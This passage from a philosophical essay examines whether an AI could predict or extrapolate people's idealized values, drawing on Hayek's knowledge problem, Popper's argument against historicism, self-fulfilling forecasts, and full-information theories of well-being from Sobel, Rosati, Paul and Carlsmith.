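In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, two years before Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter, Acemoglu raised a different objection to AI planning. He argued that Hayek was concerned mainly with how people adapt to change, and therefore with how they create information as well as how they use it. An AI that processed all existing data would still miss the information people had yet to create. Acemoglu also cited Hayek's remark that the relevant knowledge cannot enter into statistics, and concluded that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with it. This second argument is weaker, because Hayek's complaint was that statisticians lump different cases together, whereas an AI can use the individual records.

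Acemoglu's other objection is that a powerful planner who knows what people need may not care about providing it. He pointed out that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to seize grain, causing a famine that killed five million people. Acemoglu also worried that much of humanity might get its information from one model. That would also undercut Hayek's defense of learned wants.

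In the working paper *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou (2025) grants that AI improves forecasting, logistics and planning within firms and governments. Zou still defends Hayek, arguing that prediction differs from discovery and that a simulated price differs from one people reach by trading their own property. Zou also warns that people will misreport information or game whatever measure the planner uses. Davidson similarly holds that AI can process existing information but cannot have knowledge that arises only when people act.

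The reply to Buchanan's argument, that something may be predictable before it exists, also applies to the distinction between prediction and discovery. An AI can also act, as in an experiment mentioned by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig in which Anthropic let a language model run a small online shop. The model lost money, but a more capable system could try out products and learn from what sells, as shopkeepers do. It would then be taking part in the market rather than working out the result in advance.

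The Cosmos Institute's main example of a new want is the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony launched in 1979. Sony's surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Co-founder Akio Morita went ahead over the objections of the rest of the company, and the product succeeded. According to the essay, no amount of data about what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed.

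The example shows convincingly that people's present answers can be a poor guide to their later preferences. But Morita did predict those preferences. He had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach and listening to music in their cars, and a model could also have used this evidence of their behavior. People may already have wanted music wherever they went, even though they did not yet want a Walkman. The essay also picks a success. For each executive who ignored the surveys and succeeded, there may have been several who ignored them and lost money, which would make Morita's foresight look more like luck.

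Another of the essay's examples counts against its argument. The economist Israel Kirzner described a mother who pays five dollars for a toy that soothes her teething child, then sees that it is just marbles in a clear container. She had both at home but had never thought of combining them. The essay calls this a failure of alertness, which it describes as hard to program. But only the thinking was missing, as in Yudkowsky's banana example, and an AI that knew what was in her kitchen could have searched through possible toys and suggested this one.

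### Sunstein on what algorithms cannot foresee

Sunstein directly connects Hayek with algorithmic prediction. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Sunstein 2023) lists things that algorithms may fail to foresee, including the effects of social interaction, a person's mood, sudden shocks and preferences that people conceal. *The AI Calculation Debate* (Sunstein 2024) concludes that the dispute over AI prediction is in important respects the same as the older dispute over socialist planning, since the problem in both is a lack of adequate data.

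Concealed preferences are the easier case for an AI because they already exist. People who hate a government may pretend to support it, so outsiders do not see a revolution coming, but Yudkowsky's brain readout would reveal their real preferences.

The results of social interaction are harder to predict. Harvard Law School's *What AI’s good at and what it’s not* reports Sunstein's example of Connie Converse, a singer-songwriter who was barely known in her lifetime and disappeared in 1974. Decades later, a New York radio station happened to play one of her tracks. A student who became interested found her brother, and her music was eventually reissued to acclaim. To predict this, even a forecaster who understood listeners' tastes perfectly would have needed to know what the station would play and who would be listening. If small accidents like this also shape what people come to value, an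 AI would struggle to extrapolate how humankind would develop if people "had grown up farther together".

The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) reports that Sunstein concedes an AI could predict even very complex events if it knew "everything about everything". He also thinks a powerful AI might give accurate probability ranges. These could narrow as AI improves, but for some questions they will never narrow much. The width of these ranges is close to what Yudkowsky called spread, and under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI should already wait where spread is high.

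### A simulated contest between a planner and a market

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examines a program that compares planning with markets in artificial economies it generates, with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner's estimates of consumer demand are off by about 3% on average. It uses a table of how much each sector needs from the others to calculate how much each must produce. In the market, firms respond to prices over ten rounds. A third system, the "meta-market", adds more hedging against shortages and smoother prices. The program scores the results on eleven problems, such as unmet needs, inequality, rights violations and pollution, and combines the scores into a loss, where lower is better.

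The planner won in all fifteen economies. In the first ten, its average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for the meta-market. Fernández Salguero also generated another hundred economies, and the planner won in all of them.

However, the paper explains that the program gives the planner large advantages. The program assigns firms to sectors at random and never lets new ones enter, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm, while the planner produces in every sector. The planner also receives a signal drawn from hidden local information, the kind of knowledge Hayek said a planner would lack, and the program sets the planner's rights violations to zero whatever the planner does. Despite the title, the simulation does not test polycentric planning, in which regional and local bodies make some of the decisions, because no such bodies make decisions in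 it.

The simulation shows that the arithmetic is easy, since the program ran the basic calculations for 2,600 sectors in under a hundredth of a second. But the simulation generates consumers' demand before the planner or the market does anything, and nobody in it can invent a product, so the planner only has to estimate wants that already exist.

### What carries over to values

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly assume that their café manager learns tastes the neighborhood already has. The two propositions differ only in whether headquarters can obtain what she learned. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument does weaken Hayek's for settled values of this kind, since an AI might learn such values much as it might learn the manager's know-how. They say that machines may always struggle to learn human preferences perfectly, especially unusual ones, but they expect this shortfall to shrink as AI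 becomes able to learn from fewer examples.

The formation claim is that some preferences do not exist until a person has lived, chosen or dealt with others. Where this is true, an AI has no existing preference to take over. A man who moves to a small town for work may, after ten years of friendships and quarrels there, care more about the town than about his career. A perfect copy of everything he knew when he arrived would not contain this preference. An AI would have to forecast how he would change, including whom he would meet and what they would do. It might manage this roughly, as Morita did with the Walkman, but success at copying what managers know is not evidence that it could make such forecasts.

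## Logical limits on predicting what a person will come to think

A man who moves to a small town may change because of the people he meets or because of ideas that are new to him. Ideas are hard to predict because anyone who can fully state a future idea already has it. Karl Popper, a philosopher of science and lifelong friend of Hayek, based a general argument on this point. If he was right, better data and faster computers would not remove the difficulty for people or for an AI.

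### Popper's argument

Popper's target was historicism, his name for theories that claim to predict the course of history from laws of social development. Marxism was a leading example. He had long thought historicism a poor method, but in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he announced that he could now refute it on strictly logical grounds. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the five steps:

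1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism aims at such a theory, so it collapses.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outrun the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from what people knew in his day and could not account for what people would later learn about producing food.

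Popper's argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, which he found convincing in itself. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, quotes his remark that if knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He accepted that this was not a proof, and referred readers to separate work showing that no scientist or calculating machine "can possibly predict, by scientific methods, its own future results". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he inferred that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge either.

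Popper had first attempted the proof in 1950. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in that work. Two of them are meant to show that a physical predictor cannot describe its own act of describing, and cannot hold enough information about itself. For example, a computer that predicts its own state an hour from now needs a model of itself, which must include the part of the computer that runs the model, and so on without end.

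The other argument uses a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper inferred that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to determine if the information it then holds is consistent. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a computer need not attempt such questions. One that returned an error message instead would be easy to predict. They add that Popper seems to have admitted that his 1950 arguments were not fully convincing.

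Popper returned to the subject in *The Open Universe* (1982). Writing in the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith describes a further argument from the book. To predict the future to a given accuracy, a forecaster must know how accurately to measure the present. Popper argued that this question has no answer, because a vanishingly small difference at the start can produce an indefinitely large difference later. This argument has nothing to do with new ideas, but it would affect an AI making forecasts about the man in the small town if a chance meeting in his first week could decide what he cares about ten years later.

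### What logic alone can establish

In Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, the philosopher David Gordon objects that Popper's main claim rests on a definition. Popper defines "future knowledge" as what people will know later but do not know now. By that definition, nobody has any future knowledge now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. Gordon compares this argument to that of a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's conclusion doesn't follow, because the exam may not contain any questions the students can't answer.

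Gordon is right that logic cannot show that surprises are coming. But Popper's sentence starts with an "if", so he needed only the further assumption that knowledge will keep growing in ways nobody foresees, which Gordon says he would also bet on. They still disagree about whether Popper refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons", and he did not. His argument assumes that knowledge will keep shaping history as it has so far. That assumption is fairly safe, but it relies on a trend, and Popper warned historicists against basing predictions on trends because they may reverse when conditions change.

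Gordon also objects that people may foresee some important developments even if nobody can foresee them all, and this objection matters more for predicting values. He mentions that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a set. Similarly, an AI might foresee that Fred will stop hating Steve without foreseeing what will change his mind. Popper could answer that a new idea might prove any particular forecast wrong, as happened to Malthus's. But new ideas are less likely to change some attitudes than others. Most discoveries probably won't change a father's love for his daughter, though the next one might change his opinion on how to program a safe AI.

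Popper limited the argument to developments that the growth of knowledge may influence. He allowed conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what a tax cut will do under stated conditions. Extrapolation is also conditional, since it asks what Fred would want if he knew more. Popper's argument does not apply when the condition is a known fact, such as the location of the diamond, but it does apply when the condition is fifty years of further thought, because that includes the growth of knowledge he said nobody could predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that Popper thought astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system is isolated and keeps repeating itself. Neither is true of a person who is still learning.

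### Who lacks the idea

A student who has never heard a certain argument about what people owe to strangers cannot work out what she will think of it. Her teacher, who has watched twenty classes hear the argument, may predict her reaction well. Popper's reasoning rules out only the student's prediction, because the argument is new to her but not to her teacher. An AI that had learned most of what humankind knows would be in the teacher's position with nearly everyone.

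The argument also applies to a whole society. A society that includes an AI cannot predict its own discoveries, but one member can still predict what another will learn.

The difficulty returns when nobody has the idea yet. Over fifty years of growing up, people would presumably learn things that no one knows today, and an AI trying to predict what they would come to think would have to make those discoveries itself. Popper gives no reason why it could not, and a capable AI might make them sooner than people would. But it would then be doing research, and could not predict what it would find.

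The AI might also be wrong without any sign of it. It can estimate what Fred would want under each answer to a known open question, such as which animals feel pain, but it cannot list the questions that nobody has thought to ask. The estimate of spread it uses to decide when to wait would therefore leave out their possible effects on Fred's views. It could add a margin for surprises based on how often new ideas have changed people's values in the past, but it would have to guess how large that margin should be for a future unlike the past.

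### Hayek on minds that model minds

Hayek reached a similar limit through a different argument in *The Sensory Order* (1952). He treated the brain as a system that sorts nerve impulses into classes, and explanation as a complicated form of sorting in which the brain builds a model of what it explains. He argued that any system that classifies things must be more complex than the things it classifies, and concluded that a human brain can never fully explain its own operations.

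Hayek's argument depends on how he counted complexity. Suppose objects differ in ten yes-or-no attributes. Ten entries describe any one object completely, but a machine that treats every combination differently needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, responses. Hayek gave the example of a machine that sorts objects by length, which must be able to respond to many lengths although each object has only one. His other example was a calculator that can show numbers up to 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 ways to get that total alone by adding two different numbers, and the other totals add many more, so the calculator cannot display the number of different calculations it can perform.

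Hayek's argument that a brain cannot fully explain itself leaves room for an AI that predicts human minds. He wrote that a more complex brain might be able to explain what happens in ours, although it could not fully explain itself. He also accepted, as a logical possibility, that people who understood the principle of the brain might build a machine that fully reproduced its action and predicted what it would do. He admitted that this may sound paradoxical, and compared it to building a calculator that solves problems its makers have not solved. His case against planners rested on the difficulty of getting the facts, and *The Sensory Order* adds no separate barrier to an AI that has them.

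Hayek's counting argument is also weaker than it looks as a limit on self-knowledge. For example, a sorter that uses two yes-or-no attributes to put each object into one of two bins must handle four kinds of object, so there are 2⁴, or 16, possible sorters of this type. A device that could tell all 16 apart would have to be more complex than any of them. But a four-line table completely describes any single sorter, and a machine can easily store such a table about itself, just as a computer can store a full copy of its own program. The counting argument therefore shows that a mind cannot distinguish every possible mind of its own kind. To show that a mind cannot describe itself, Hayek needed his other argument, that a complete picture of the mind's picture of the world would have to contain a picture of that picture, and so on.

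Another claim in the book is a bigger problem for extrapolation. Hayek held that each mental event is what it is because of its relations to all the others, so nobody can fully explain one without explaining the whole mind. If so, an AI could not extrapolate Fred's affection for his children separately from his fears, memories and habits. But Hayek was discussing complete explanations in physical terms. He granted that people can use their own experience of having a mind to understand others, and even to predict them "in some measure", as Fred's friends do without a theory of his whole brain.

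### Patterns and particulars

Hayek distinguished between explaining the principle on which something works and explaining it in detail. Someone who knows how clocks work can say that the hands will turn at constant speeds, but not where they will point at a given moment. The missing details are easy to add for a clock, but Hayek thought that even someone who fully understood how ocean waves form would probably never predict the shape of a wave at a particular place and time, because too many variables affect it. Marsh (2010), in *Hayek*, traces the phrase "explanation of the principle" into Hayek's later essays, where it became the idea that people who study complex systems can predict patterns but not particular events.

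Predictions about values can have either form. People who discover that a habit of theirs hurts a friend will usually want to change it, and this pattern is probably reliable. But we can't predict from it whether Fred would give up the habit if it were also his greatest pleasure. A pattern might be enough to keep an AI from doing something that almost everyone would reject, such as filling the solar system with paperclips, but it would be far less useful for deciding whether a particular man should value his town above his career.

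Hayek treated the difference as one of degree, since a more complex model usually gets closer to the particular case. He therefore gave no general reason to think that a person's values are more like waves than clocks. Finding out requires testing how much predictions about individuals improve as models get more detailed.

### Forecasts that people hear

A forecast can also fail because the person hears it. Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, based an argument about free will on this in the 1960s. Suppose a scientist who knows everything about Fred's brain writes down what Fred will decide tomorrow. If Fred reads the forecast and believes it, his brain changes, and the description the scientist worked from is out of date. The scientist could allow for this by writing a forecast that will come true if Fred believes it, but that forecast may be false if he does not. MacKay concluded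 that there is no forecast Fred must accept whatever he does, and that his choice remains "logically indeterminate" until he makes it.

Rummens and Cuypers reject this conclusion. MacKay in effect counts a forecast as true only if it would hold whether or not Fred heard or believed it. They find this requirement implausible, because what people do ordinarily depends on earlier events, and hearing a forecast is one of them. If the scientist seals the forecast in an envelope and Fred then acts as predicted, the forecast was true.

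They defend a narrower result, which needs no assumptions about free will. One machine must print 0 or 1 to predict whether a second machine will output 0 or 1. A few lines of code could make the second machine read the prediction and always output the opposite, so the prediction can't be correct.

More knowledge does not help the predictor. Suppose it prints 0 whenever it finds no solution. Even the predictor can then work out that the contrarian will choose 1, but if it printed 1, the contrarian would choose 0. An observer outside the system, whose forecast never reaches the contrarian, can correctly predict 1. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish this external predictability from the embedded predictability available to someone inside the same world. An AI is inside the world, but this often makes little difference, just as astronomers' calculations have no noticeable effect on Jupiter's orbit.

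Keeping a forecast from someone may not prevent them from making it false. The philosopher Michael Scriven pointed out in 1965 that a contrarian can defeat an undisclosed prediction if they have the same information as the predictor and can work out the prediction themselves. People with access to the AI forecasting them might be able to do this.

Few people are strict contrarians, and most react only partly to a forecast. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about economic forecasts, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, showed that a public forecast can still be correct if it takes the reaction into account. Suppose an AI announces that a share p of the population will endorse some value, and that people dislike following the crowd, so the share who endorse it after hearing the forecast is 0.9 − 0.5p. If the AI announces 80%, only 50% endorse the value, and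 if it announces 40%, 70% do. The forecast is correct only if p = 0.9 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6, or 60%.

If the result changes smoothly with the AI's announced forecast, without jumps, at least one forecast will match the result. The result cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. So as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the result starts at or above it and ends at or below it, and the two must be equal at some point. To find that point, the AI would have to know how people would respond to forecasts that nobody has yet made.

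A contrarian who makes a yes-or-no choice jumps from one answer to the other, so no yes-or-no forecast can be right once he hears it. Announcing odds might help, because if Fred's chance of saying yes varied smoothly with the odds he heard, some odds would be right. He could still defeat the forecast by always choosing the answer with the lower announced odds, unless he tossed a coin when the odds were 50%.

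Even a correct public forecast may be poor evidence of what people value. In the example, 60% endorse the value after hearing that 60% will, but without any announcement the share might have been 75%. There may also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose people do follow the crowd, and a published forecast of p leads a share of 3p² − 2p³ to endorse the value. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would all come true. An AI that published any of these would be accurate, but its choice of forecast would also determine how many people came to endorse the value.

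Keeping a prediction secret avoids this problem. In Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*, Hari Seldon predicts the future of a civilization, and Daily Philosophy's *Asimov's Psychohistory* notes that his predictions must stay secret so that people do not interfere with them. Marx published his, and McDonough points out that capitalists could read his account of capitalism's weaknesses and change their practices to prevent the revolution he predicted. But an AI that hides its forecast of what Fred will value cannot ask him what he thinks of it. Yudkowsky's measure of distance depends on how readily Fred would accept the result once someone explained it to him, so the AI would at least have to predict that conversation.

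People who hear a forecast of what they will do need not defy it. In an example from Rummens and Cuypers, a man learns of a prediction that he will help his neighbor fix a shed tomorrow. If he sees no good reason not to help, he can do so freely and the prediction comes true. They suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions revealed to them. Similarly, a woman who hears that she will come to care more about her town could consider the reasons and decide whether she agrees.

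This problem mainly affects forecasts of later preferences, because real people may hear those forecasts. The Fred who has reflected for fifty years exists only in the AI's calculation, so nobody can tell him the forecast. But if he "knew more", he might also know what the AI had concluded about him. If he would reject any conclusion because he knew the AI had reached it, there may be no fact about what he would want. The designers could exclude this knowledge from the extrapolation, but then they would be withholding a relevant fact from someone who is meant to be well informed.

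### Running the reflection in full

Even if the AI keeps its forecast secret, it still has to work out the answer. Hayek observed that before his imagined machine produces its results, its makers know only that the results will satisfy certain conditions. Similarly, the only way for an AI to learn where Fred's reflection leads might be to run a simulated Fred through all fifty years, including the friendships, books, quarrels and illnesses. The AI would then have an answer, but those years would still have to be lived through in the simulation.

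The formation claim would still be true in such a simulation, since the preference would not exist until someone had lived through the years that produced it. But the real Fred could learn the result tomorrow. The AI could also run the fifty years many times to see how much the results varied, which no one can do with a real life. However, if the simulation were detailed enough for the simulated Fred to have experiences, his griefs would be real, and each run would add to them. The AI would also have to simulate everyone else to include how people would influence one another.

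It could avoid most of this with a shortcut. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 5,050 immediately. Other processes seem to have no such formula. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than running it. Alan Turing also proved in 1936 that no general method can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. So no shortcut works for every process, but human reflection might still have one.

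Shortcuts are most likely where different lines of reasoning lead to the same conclusion. If Fred has added up his bills wrongly, an AI can add them up itself instead of simulating him checking them, because anyone who checks carefully will get the same total. It can likewise answer the question itself in the diamond example, and wherever a preference depends only on a mistake about the facts. It cannot do this if the result depends on the order in which Fred encounters the arguments, or if the question has no answer apart from what he concludes, as may be the case with whether to care more about a town or a career.

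The AI could also take a statistical shortcut and base its prediction on what happened to similar people. This may work well for changes that many people have gone through, such as becoming a parent. But no one has gone through fifty years of idealized reflection, so the AI could test such a shortcut only against its own full simulations, which might contain the same errors.

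## Philosophical arguments about the fully informed self

Even if an AI could simulate Fred's fifty years of reflection without error, its designers would still have to decide what the simulated Fred learns first and give the real Fred a reason to accept the result. Philosophers have debated similar questions for decades in discussing full-information accounts of a person's good.

On a full-information account, something is good for you because a fully informed version of you would want it for you. The idea goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. Richard Brandt developed it in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), where he asked which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. David Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. According to David Sobel's *Subjectivism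 and Idealization* (2009), Lewis required a perfectly accurate imagination of the options, but not knowledge of every truth.

The words "for you" are needed because a fully informed person has different needs from the actual person. In a LessWrong article, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. Their fully informed self already knows the time and so has no wish to look it up. To handle such cases, Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what the informed self would want the actual self to want. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, calls the actual person A and the informed one A+, who knows A's history, psychology and options, and reasons without mistakes.

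Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that A+ cannot reasonably want A to want something that A has no rational way of coming to want. On this view, A+ can advise A only as far as A+ could reliably explain the advice. Yudkowsky's measure of distance concerns the same difficulty.

These accounts define a person's good, while CEV only estimates what the person would want. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, a definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, but an estimate can be useful when it is roughly right. This difference helps CEV if the AI lacks knowledge about what Fred would want, but not if there is no fact for the AI to estimate.

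### Why one person cannot compare every life

Sobel later defended idealization, but in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) he argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. His main argument runs as follows:

1. To rank the lives open to a person, her informed self must know what each would be like for her.
2. She can learn what some of these lives are like only by living them.
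3. Living one life can leave her unable to experience another as she otherwise would have.
4. So no single version of her can know what all the lives are like and compare them accurately.

Someone might reject the second premise and give the informed self detailed reports of each life, an approach Sobel called the report model. A woman could learn from a report that new parents sleep badly and rarely regret having children, but Sobel thought some lives contain experiences that no report could convey.

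She could instead live the lives one after another, but her memories of earlier lives can change how she experiences later ones. In his 2009 paper, Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. A woman who remembers many kisses can't find out what another would have been like as her first. Campbell imagines a person whose possible lives all include 1963. If she remembers the earlier lives, the news of President Kennedy's assassination will shock her only the first time she hears it.

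In Sobel's amnesia model, a person forgets each life before she begins the next and recovers all her memories at the end. Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it. If she ends up with a skeptic's outlook, she may be unable to appreciate the devout life she remembers. The process might also drive her insane. The designers could insist on a version of her who stays sane, but that version might be too unlike her to serve as her standard. Her outlook would also change over time, so her informed selves at different ages might give conflicting advice.

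If the argument works, more data would not help the AI find a complete ranking, because none would exist. Many particular comparisons would still be possible. One reader of Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's paper, replied that they could easily rank a day with a good book above a day of being beaten by angry baboons. Another answered that a few easy cases do not refute a claim about all cases, just as seeing that one program stops does not refute Turing's proof about the halting problem. Both readers are right, though an AI might need only the easy cases.

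Gwern objects that Sobel requires a judge who never errs, and that we can drop this requirement. This is a good reply when the judge only lacks information. But a judgment can be approximately correct only if there is a correct answer, and Sobel's argument puts that in doubt for the hard comparisons. A better reply is that the ranking may have gaps and still be usable, just as we use the word "bald" even though some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

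Campbell tries to make the comparison workable by having the informed self relive the lives in pairs and judge only which felt more satisfying. The more satisfying life gets two points, and a near tie gives each life one. Suppose life X nearly ties with Y, and Y with Z, but X clearly beats Z. X then gets three points, Y two and Z one, so the scores rank the lives despite the ties. Campbell expects different judges to agree, because how satisfying a life felt is a fact about that life. However, he grants that someone's most satisfying life might be that of a serial killer, and that most people would not want this for themselves, so his method measures something other than idealized preferences.

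crazy88 and the co-author propose a parliament instead. The AI simulates many versions of a person, starting from different ages and following different paths, and these versions vote and trade with one another. Nobody has to live every life, so nobody needs amnesia. But no member can compare all the lives either, and the designers must choose the members with care. If most paths drive the person mad, a random selection would produce a mad majority.

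### Whether the informed self has authority

In 1995 the philosopher Connie Rosati raised a different problem, assuming that something is good for a person only if that person could care about it. Vast knowledge and experience would change a woman's personality, including what moves her and what she notices. Her informed self might then recommend a life she does not care about, and its greater knowledge does not by itself give her a reason to defer to it.

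In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined an enhanced version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill a world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. This "galaxy Joe" cannot explain the appeal in terms Carlsmith would understand, but insists that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same enhancement, but he can't tell whether it would give him insight or replace him with an alien. He also asks whether someone deciding whether to euthanize a dog should consult a version of the dog with a godlike mind. Hardly anyone would, and it is hard to say why consulting such an enhanced version is more acceptable for a human.

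Sobel noted in 1994 that the informed self might even advise the actual person to die. Someone used to a far richer existence might see an ordinary life the way we would see our own after severe brain damage. That judgment could come from the contrast between the two lives, and the ordinary life might still be well worth living.

Rosati's objection applies even if an AI could predict exactly what the informed woman would want, because that preference might still have no authority over the actual woman. In 1996 Rosati proposed a remedy. As Sobel summarizes it, we should look to the desires we would have under conditions that we ourselves find authoritative, at least when we are sober and aware. This gives the actual woman a say in who advises her, but it also requires the AI to learn her views about kinds of reflection she has probably never considered.

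### Experiences that change the standard

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices such as whether to have a first child. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it and it changes what she cares about most. The usual way to choose is to estimate how much one would value each outcome and pick the better one. Paul argues that a woman can't make this estimate for parenthood beforehand, and that she may no longer hold the preferences she based it on after she becomes a parent.

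The first difficulty is about what the woman knows, and an AI could get around it by forecasting from the experiences of similar parents. Paul objects that if the woman just followed such evidence, she would give up choosing from her own point of view. That objection gives her a reason to hesitate, but it doesn't make the forecast less accurate.

Better forecasts do not remove the second difficulty. Suppose the AI correctly predicts that the woman will be glad she had a child if she has one, and glad she did not if she remains childless. These predictions do not tell it which future she should have. Her two later selves may also have such different standards that someone would have to decide how to compare them before the AI could work out which would be more strongly glad. Paul suggests that the woman can choose according to whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she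 would become. That is a preference she has now, so an AI could ask her about it.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard looks at people who change their values gradually and on purpose. For example, a student takes a music class because she wants to love classical music, although it still bores her. If she only wanted a good grade, she would be pursuing something she already valued. Callard thinks the student instead has a dim sense of a value she does not yet hold, and knows that it is dim. Her reason for attending is partly that the music is worth loving in a way she expects to understand later.

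This student gives her later self the authority that Rosati found missing, because she expects the experienced listener to be a better judge than she is. An AI could learn this about her today. But her love of music does not exist yet, so Callard's account supports the formation claim for such values. The AI could help her more by suggesting what to listen to next than by telling her what she will eventually like. It also could not assume that she gives every later self the same authority, since fifty years of reflection might change her in many ways besides making her the music lover she asked to become.

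### Why correct people's desires at all

David Enoch questioned the practice of idealizing desires in *Why Idealize?* (2005). It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be right and there would be no reason to charge the battery. Enoch argued that, similarly, we have reason to improve the conditions under which people form desires if good desires track an independent truth about value. But subjectivists, who think that a person's desires make things good for that person, deny that there is such a truth.

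Enoch argues that subjectivists therefore face a dilemma. If they rely on people's actual desires, they get clearly wrong answers, as when someone wants to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin. If they idealize the desires, they get better answers, but seem to have adjusted the theory to fit answers they already accepted. Enoch exempts subjectivists who openly set out to revise our ordinary ideas about value. Sobel observes that many prominent defenders of idealization do this, so the exemption covers many of the philosophers Enoch was criticizing.

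Sobel's main reply is that idealization gives people an accurate picture of what they are choosing. He compares it to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have the person cleanse their palate between flavors, and would vary the order so that a lingering taste of toothpaste did not always spoil the same one. This procedure shows the person how each flavor tastes, and the tester needs no view about which ought to win. Similarly, a woman who wants to marry a man she badly misjudges wants the marriage she imagines, and in a sense does not want the one she would get.

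This convincingly defends correcting people's picture of their options, which covers the diamond and most of what Yudkowsky meant by "knew more". It gives less support to removing Fred's hatred, because Fred might know exactly what killing Steve would be like and still want to do it. Sobel also concedes that his own argument about first kisses would damage full-information accounts if nobody can have an accurate picture of every option. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

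The dispute also means that anyone who treats CEV as an estimate has to decide whether what is good for Fred is independent of his idealized preferences. If it is, idealizing his desires makes sense for the same reason as charging the watch, but his idealized preferences are only evidence of what is good for him. If his idealized preferences are themselves the standard, the designers need another reason for each condition they impose on his reflection.

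### Two orders of reflection

Reflection is path-dependent if its end point depends on the order or manner in which someone reflects. Suppose Maya is writing a will that divides $100,000 between her relatives and a charity that treats sick children abroad. She first plans to give $50,000 to each. There are two serious arguments she has not heard. One is that a child's suffering matters no less when the child is far away. The other is that people owe special loyalty to those who have shared their lives, and that someone who treats a sister like a stranger has misunderstood what a sister is.

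Maya tests each argument against what she already believes, as most careful people do. If she already plans to give the charity at least $40,000, the argument about distant children persuades her to add $30,000. If she plans to give no more than $60,000, the argument about loyalty persuades her to subtract $30,000. When her plan is outside the range for either argument, she finds that argument too far from her considered views and doesn't change her plan in response to it.

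If Maya hears the argument about distant children first, the charity's share rises to $80,000, and she becomes too committed to them for the argument about loyalty to persuade her. If she hears the argument about loyalty first, the share falls to $20,000, and the argument about distant children no longer persuades her. In both cases she has heard both arguments and made no mistake about the facts, and going back over the argument she rejected would not change her mind. If she considered both arguments together from the start, both would persuade her and their effects would cancel out, leaving the share at $50,000.

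An AI given these rules could predict all three results perfectly, but that would not settle what Maya wants on reflection, because nothing in the example determines which procedure counts. A parliament of Mayas would have the same problem. If two thirds of its members had heard about distant children first, a majority vote would give the charity $80,000, while averaging their views would give it $60,000. The designers would have to choose both the mix of members and the rule for combining their views.

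Path dependence could also make the AI underestimate its uncertainty. If its designers fixed one order in advance, every run would end at the same figure. The AI would find the disagreement between orders only if it tried other reasonable ones.

### Choosing a way to reflect

Carlsmith argued in 2021 that this choice is itself a choice about values. He contrasts people with a simple robot whose goal of maximizing paperclips is written in a line of its program. We could give the robot more knowledge and intelligence without changing that line, and so find out what it would do if better informed. Yudkowsky hoped to separate what people value from what they believe, which would be easy with such a robot. But human brains have no such line. Our beliefs, habits and values are mixed together, so a procedure for separating them partly determines what we turn out to value.

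Maya can learn every fact, including the content of both arguments, without learning how much weight to give a principle that clashes with her feelings, so she can't identify the right procedure from the facts alone. Scientists prefer simple theories partly because such theories have often turned out to be true. If there is no independent truth about values, that record gives no reason to prefer a simple morality.

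Another option is to use whatever procedure Maya favors. She may never have thought about it, though, and her answer might depend on her mood. She could also choose badly. Carlsmith points out that some people would choose a procedure that locked in their present beliefs before they learned much. If Maya's views about how to reflect overrule all her other values, we also need a reason to give them that priority. She might reasonably reject a way of reflecting because it would make her stop caring about her sister.

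Asking which procedure an idealized Maya would favor is circular, since we would first have to know how to idealize her. Requiring only that the final Maya approve of the procedure she went through doesn't help either. A brainwashed person might approve of the brainwashing, and Maya will approve whether she heard about distant children first and leaves the charity $80,000, or didn't and leaves it $20,000.

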